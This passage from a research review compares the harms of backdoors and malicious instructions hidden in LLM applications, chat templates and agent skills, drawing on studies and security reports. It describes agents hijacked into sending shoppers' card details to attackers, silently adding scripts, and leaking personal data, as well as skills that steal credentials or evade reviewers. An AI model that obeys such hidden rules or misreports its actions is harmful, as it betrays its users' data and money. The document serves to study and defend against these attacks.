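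The trigger worked in 94% to 99% of test queries, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words. Single-word triggers also went off by accident in about 1% of general questions, compared with 0.3% or less for triggers of two or more words. Scores on a standard conversation test dropped by less than 1%, so users would have little reason to suspect a problem with the model.

Zhang and Pei estimated the total leak over several turns with a calculation instead of running full conversations with users. They assumed a profile of ten items, such as name, age and email address, with up to two new items leaked on each successful turn. The trigger worked 97% of the time on average, and 81% of the steering replies got past the stricter of two filters. Over five turns, that gives roughly

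5 × 2 × 0.97 × 0.81 ≈ 7.9 items

Zhang and Pei report a leak of about 7.8 items and call it an upper bound, because it assumes a user who keeps talking and answers the questions. They estimate that the total falls to about 5.2 items if there is a 75% chance on each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active, to 2.6 at 50%, and to 0.8 at 25%. The exact figures are doubtful, because the formula printed for these estimates already gives about 5.2 for a fully cooperative user. But it makes sense that people who change the subject or refuse to answer would reveal much less.

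A builder could get such follow-up questions without training a model. Claire's instructions already told it to keep drawing out sensitive information, though nobody measured how much people would have revealed.

Zhang and Pei tested filters that checked the text coming back to the agent, but the stolen data left in the agent's own request. They recommend limiting which sites an agent can contact, inspecting what it sends, and requiring special permission for it to both read private memory and contact sites without restriction in the same run. They did not test these measures, but the first two would work even if the user never read a permission request.

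## Harm, visibility and real-world use compared

A leaked diagnosis is hard to compare with a slanted list of headphones, partly because researchers tested these payloads on different models and measured them differently. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a common test in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, where they tried several payloads on the same group of models.

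### Several payloads on the same models

Fogel and colleagues hid their rules in the chat template that comes with a downloadable model. This puts at risk developers who download an altered copy and the people who use what they build with it. The weights stayed the same, and the model still had to read and follow a hidden instruction, so the results are a reasonable guide to how a prompt-level backdoor would behave on these models, though a builder's own prompt might produce different rates.

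The main tests covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each test with and without the hidden rule, and with and without the trigger, to check that the trigger phrase alone didn't change the answers. The triggers were phrases users might well type anyway, such as a request for a precise answer or for references.

The first payload was a plausible wrong answer to a factual question. The models normally answered 89.6% of questions correctly, but only 14.8% when the rule and the trigger were both present. In that condition, the largest Llama model got about one question in 500 right. With only the rule or only the trigger, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for his son, one model answered that he wanted him to become a doctor. The correct answer is a priest, but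 few people would think to check.

The second payload was a link to an address the attacker chose. The models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a chat page doesn't normally display, and 67% when they had to encode it. They never included it without the trigger.

To put the wrong answers on the same scale, one can ask what share of the correct answers the rule destroyed:

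1 − 0.148 / 0.896 ≈ 0.83

This is close to the rate for the undisplayed link. Larger models produced the encoded link more often than smaller ones, so its lower rate is probably due to the difficulty of writing it and is weak evidence that models resist this payload. The rates also don't show which link would harm the most people. Readers can only click on a link they can see, so the other two are dangerous mainly if another program reads the answer.

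The third payload was meant to make an AI agent do something for the attacker while it worked on the user's task, and its success depended much more on the model. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases on GPT-OSS-20B, 61% on a Mistral model and 19% on Qwen3-8B. In a second set of tasks, where the agent had to pick the attacker's tool over legitimate ones, the Mistral model did so 83% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B did so 34% of the time, but it also picked that tool 17% of the time without any tampering.

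When the attack on Qwen failed, the model had usually focused on the user's task or run out of room for its reasoning, so its low rate doesn't seem to come from caution. When the attack succeeded, the reasoning always mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the agent payload in two realistic settings. In the first, a shopping agent bought two items from a mock store. As soon as the payment form appeared, the agent sent the shopper's name, address and full card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four triggered trials and in none of the three trials without the trigger. Four trials are very few, since a rule that worked only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four. In the second setting, the user asked a coding agent to get a web application ready for release. The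 agent did so but also added an outside script, which it did not mention in its explanation.

The attack success rate alone is a poor guide to harm. If 1,000 people triggered each of these rules, about 900 would get the visible link. If they clicked as rarely as the people in the 2024 advertising study, about 35 would open it, and fewer would type in a password. The wrong-answer rule would produce about 750 extra errors, most of them harmless if the questions were trivia. If the card rule worked even half the time, 500 people would have to cancel their cards, and some would lose money first.

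Fogel and colleagues argue that an ordinary reader would see no sign that the answers were wrong and that the shopper would see a normal purchase. Both claims are plausible, but they are the researchers' judgment, because no users took part in these experiments.

### What surveys of application stores found

These experiments show what a hidden rule can do. Surveys of public applications should show how common such rules are, but the surveyors usually couldn't read the applications' instructions.

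For *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 applications from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI. They obtained the instructions of only 57,317 (7.29%), and the share for the GPT Store was 3.46%.

Hou and colleagues reported that 1,366 applications collected sensitive personal data in violation of their privacy policies. They read the descriptions of the outside services these applications used and compared the types of data mentioned with privacy policies. They did not observe any data being sent, so the figure is not evidence of widespread leaks. The service with the most excess data types was run by the US National Park Service, and one of those types was "passport", which may well refer to the souvenir booklet that visitors can have stamped at parks. PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the Greek government's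 open data site were also in the top ten.

The 1,366 are about a quarter of the applications whose outside services Hou and colleagues could examine. Wei and Xue checked 1,568 GPTs with such services and found only 8 whose stated function didn't need the data. The gap suggests that most of the 1,366 were careless about paperwork, though a few could be worse. In Hou and colleagues' data, 14 services listed conversation history among the data they collected and two listed health records, although some may have needed this data.

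Hou and colleagues also classified 15,996 applications, 27.9% of those with readable instructions, as having malicious intent. They looked for toxic content, and most of what they found was sexual, violent or profane. The words that counted toward the total included "love", "fight" and "power", which also appear in ordinary role-playing games. Another 616 applications could help with tasks such as writing malware or phishing messages, but their users would be attacking other people rather than being harmed by a hidden rule.

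Of 42,892 applications, 35% had descriptions that matched their instructions poorly, which may be the most relevant result. A builder with a hidden rule would normally leave it out of the description, so mismatches are a sensible place to start looking for hidden rules. Short, vague descriptions can also cause mismatches, and missing or mismatched details were common reasons for low scores.

More than half of the Character.AI applications that Hou and colleagues considered malicious had over 5,000 interactions, and the most popular had nearly 32 million. Even a rule that is rarely triggered could affect many people in an application used that much.

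*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports no malicious redirects among 1,000 GPTs, so its only example is one built for the study, which sent users to gambling sites. Even if the 1,000 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or 9,000 of the 3 million GPTs. A tester could also miss a link that appears only after a trigger. Tao and colleagues did find a public GPT that gave users targeted advertising. Advertising is therefore one of the few payloads known to have appeared in a custom GPT that the researchers hadn't built themselves.

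The clearest public cases of steering are companies' attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, which Microsoft caught, and the changes to Grok's system prompt. Both come from outside these stores.

### Malicious agent skills

Agent skills provide much better evidence of real attacks, because researchers can download the whole folder, read the instructions and run the scripts.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. A first scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The registries removed all 157. One skill called "email" secretly copied the attacker on every message. More than half of the confirmed skills came from one attacker who imitated well-known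 brands.

Only a small share of suspicious skills proved malicious, so larger totals may overstate how many are harmful. Most of the skills that set off an alarm when run but were not confirmed as malicious were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes skills meant to cause harm from those that merely have more permissions than they should, but a count of risky skills can include both.

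Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, reviewed 359 by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 49 were fairly openly malicious, sometimes with words like "stealer" in the title, and 82 were disguised as ordinary tools. Among the disguised skills, the main purpose was stealing passwords, keys or other credentials in 35, installing malicious software in 34, switching off safety controls in four, intercepting the user's messages in four, connecting the agent to an attacker's server in three, and planting further hidden skills in two.

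The 34 installers are best understood as malware. Their text persuades the agent or the user to install a program, and once that program is running, the model's behavior no longer matters. Many of the skills that stole credentials are closer to the hidden instructions in a custom GPT. One, presented as a way to prepare a project for release, used written instructions to make the agent itself upload every file likely to contain a password or key. The four skills that intercepted messages are most similar to the therapy assistant and the other leaking GPTs.

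The location of the malicious text doesn't determine a skill's type. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 84% of the malicious elements were in the instruction file, yet 110 of the 157 skills relied on downloading and running outside code without trying to override the agent's other instructions. Only 16 tried to override those instructions without downloading and running outside code, mostly to control the agent.

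*MalSkillBench* shows an even clearer imbalance. It collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 609 of them (86.6%) delivered malware. Only 12 targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions, including one that rewrote the agent's purpose to serve the skill's author. Just one of the 703 inserted biased or false content into answers, the category that would include wrong answers, slanted recommendations and hidden advertisements.

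Such skills may be more common in reality than in the study's collection, which was built from published reports of malicious skills. It therefore depends on what others had already caught, and scanners are much better at catching malware. Two AI-based scanners in the study detected 97% and 99% of attacks through code but only 32% and 36% of skills that manipulated content. The best scanner detected over 91% of every type, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills. A skill that quietly recommends one brand of headphones could stay in a marketplace for a long time without being detected or counted.

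Motive may also explain some of the imbalance. A thief can use a stolen key immediately but earns nothing by making an assistant give a wrong answer about Tesla's father. People who profit from slanted advice tend to be sellers, and Microsoft's cases suggest that sellers have found easier ways to reach an assistant than publishing a skill.

### How many people malicious skills reach

The share of malicious skills varies greatly between reports. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of over 800 planted in the ClawHub marketplace, at one time roughly 20% of its skills. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among 30,228 ClawHub skills, or 0.16%. Removals and the marketplace's growth could account for much of the difference, and their method would also have missed some malicious skills. A few attackers can change the share quickly, since two accounts produced 81% of the 703 publicly collected skills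 in *MalSkillBench*.

Download counts are a better measure of reach than the number of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes August 2026 findings by the security company Zenity Labs. Attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be much lower, because some people may have downloaded a skill before attackers added the code, or never used it.

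Reading a skill before installing it doesn't protect against this approach either, because the malicious code isn't there yet. Even a careful reading of the final version may not be enough. Etteib and colleagues' two reviewers had three and five years of experience in computer security and read each skill in full, but 121 of the 359 cases remained in dispute. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, reports that some skill authors deliberately hide instructions from reviewers.

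### Why conditional rules are underrepresented

Most of the malicious skills in these studies have no trigger of their own, so they belong with the always-on instructions. An agent normally loads a skill only for matching requests, but once active, the "email" skill copied every message and the release tool uploaded its files every time. The installers could cause harm during setup, before the user had asked for anything.

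Liu and colleagues did find conditional triggers, which made up 18.4% of the undocumented behaviors in the confirmed malicious skills. The tests may have missed many more, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. Of 413 suspicious but unconfirmed skills that the researchers examined, 93.2% contained triggers that the tests hadn't activated. If that rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, about 3,850 of them would contain such a trigger, more than 20 times the number of confirmed malicious skills.

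Those 3,850 aren't necessarily backdoors. The paper doesn't break down what the dormant code would have done, and harmless programs can also contain steps that run only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 157 are a lower bound. Their method could confirm a malicious skill only if it misbehaved during the test, which a prompt-level backdoor avoids doing.

The public record therefore contains hundreds of malicious skills but very little on prompt-level backdoors in customized applications. Grok's change in May 2025 may have been a conditional rule that misfired. None of the store surveys documents a custom GPT with a working backdoor, apart from those that researchers built.

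### The payloads side by side

The table below combines these findings with the results for each payload. The entries for loss and strength of evidence are judgments, while those for detection are measurements. "None found" means no published test with users was found, though one may exist.

| Payload | Loss per event | Reach | Can it be undone? | Where a sign appears | Measured detection by users | Strength of evidence |
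|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Usually small; large if phishing or unsafe code gets through | Users and third parties, such as people whose messages get blocked | Often, once someone finds the error | Nowhere, unless someone knows the right label | None found | Strong in the laboratory; no public case found |
| Wrong answer | From trivial to serious, depending on the question | Mostly the user | Usually, if the user hasn't acted on it | Nowhere, without a second source | None found | Strong in the laboratory; almost no public cases |
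| Steered purchase | Small for a book, $500 to $1,000 for a flight, possibly more for a loan | Anyone who asks for that kind of advice | Sometimes, through a refund | In the answer, if the user can compare the options | 15% to 22% of book buyers reported bias; 61% noticed with only two products | Strong for always-on instructions; companies have tried it through memory |
| Slanted opinion | Very small per conversation | Users, and everyone else if it affects a vote | Unclear; some of the effect lasted three weeks | Across many answers | 54% when asked directly, little better than guessing | Strong, including a large test of a conditional rule; public cases involving Grok |
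| Hidden advertisement | The cost of a worse or unneeded product | Anyone who raises a related subject | Often, through a return | In the answer | 67% to 88% noticed products or brands; fewer recognized advertising | Moderate; one known public GPT |
| Fraudulent link | An account or savings | Users who click and enter their details | The password, yes; the money, often not | In the link's address and on the page it opens | None found | Good evidence that models write the links, none on how many users fall for them |
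| Insecure code | Nothing until someone attacks, then possibly thousands of records | Everyone whose data the program holds | The code, yes; stolen data, no | In the code | 0% to 30% of developers avoided the weakness, depending on the task | Moderate; 30 developers and a trained backdoor |
| Destructive code or malware | Files, passwords or money | The person who runs it, and sometimes their customers | Often not | In the code or command, before it runs | 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command | Strong; hundreds of public skills, mostly without a known trigger |
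| Leak through an image | Whatever the user typed | Every user of the application | No, though users can change a password | Only in the browser's developer tools | None found | Good demonstrations, many since fixed; no criminal case found |
| Leak through a tool call | Whatever the user typed or the agent can read | Every user of the application | No, with the same exception | In a permission request, if one appears | None found for a leaking GPT; in a related test, 60% of excessive actions went ahead | Good demonstrations; similar skills found in public |
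| Leak through code execution | Whatever the user typed or uploaded | Every user of the application | No, with the same exception | Nowhere | None found | One demonstration by Check Point, since fixed |

The percentages in the detection column measure different things. The book buyers said whether they had noticed any bias, while the testers had to stop a command. Noticing also didn't always protect people, since the assistant in the two-product test still shifted the choices of those who noticed. The code figure comes from what the developers handed in, so it includes people who avoided a weakness by luck.

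Steered purchases may deserve more concern than the loss from each one suggests, because the hidden instructions work without a rare trigger or a further mistake by the victim. In the flight experiments, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. If 1,000 travelers asked and a tenth of those who got that recommendation followed it, 47 people would overpay by a total of $23,500 to $47,000. A thief might take about as much from one or two people's savings accounts, but the 47 travelers would have no fraud to report.

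Advertisements are the easiest payload to notice, but the percentages overstate how much easier they are to notice than steering, because some people who saw the product names thought they were part of the answer. Putting advertisements in a labeled box next to the answer avoids this confusion, but a builder who hides the promotion has no reason to use one.

Some of the best evidence concerns slanted opinions, and it shows one of the smallest effects measured. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, the closest anyone has come to testing a conditional rule on people in daily life, found no change in opinions distinguishable from zero. The harm to one user is minor, but a slanted voter guide with millions of users could affect a close election even if it changed few minds.

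Insecure code can reach more people than any other payload in the table, because it can harm people who don't use AI. The evidence for it is only moderate despite the striking figures, partly because nearly all the developers without an AI tool made the same mistake in the database task.

Malware has the strongest record of real use, but it depends less on the model than any other payload. Malicious downloads were a threat long before AI assistants existed. Now an agent may read the instructions, install the program and report success while the user is doing something else.

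The three kinds of leak could do a user the same harm, since each gives the attacker the same information. They differ mainly in whether the user has a chance to stop them. A tool call may produce a permission request, while the image and code-execution leaks happened without warning. Now that OpenAI has acted against those two, a builder who wanted to collect conversations would probably find it easier to use an ordinary connection to an outside service and give users a plausible reason to approve it.
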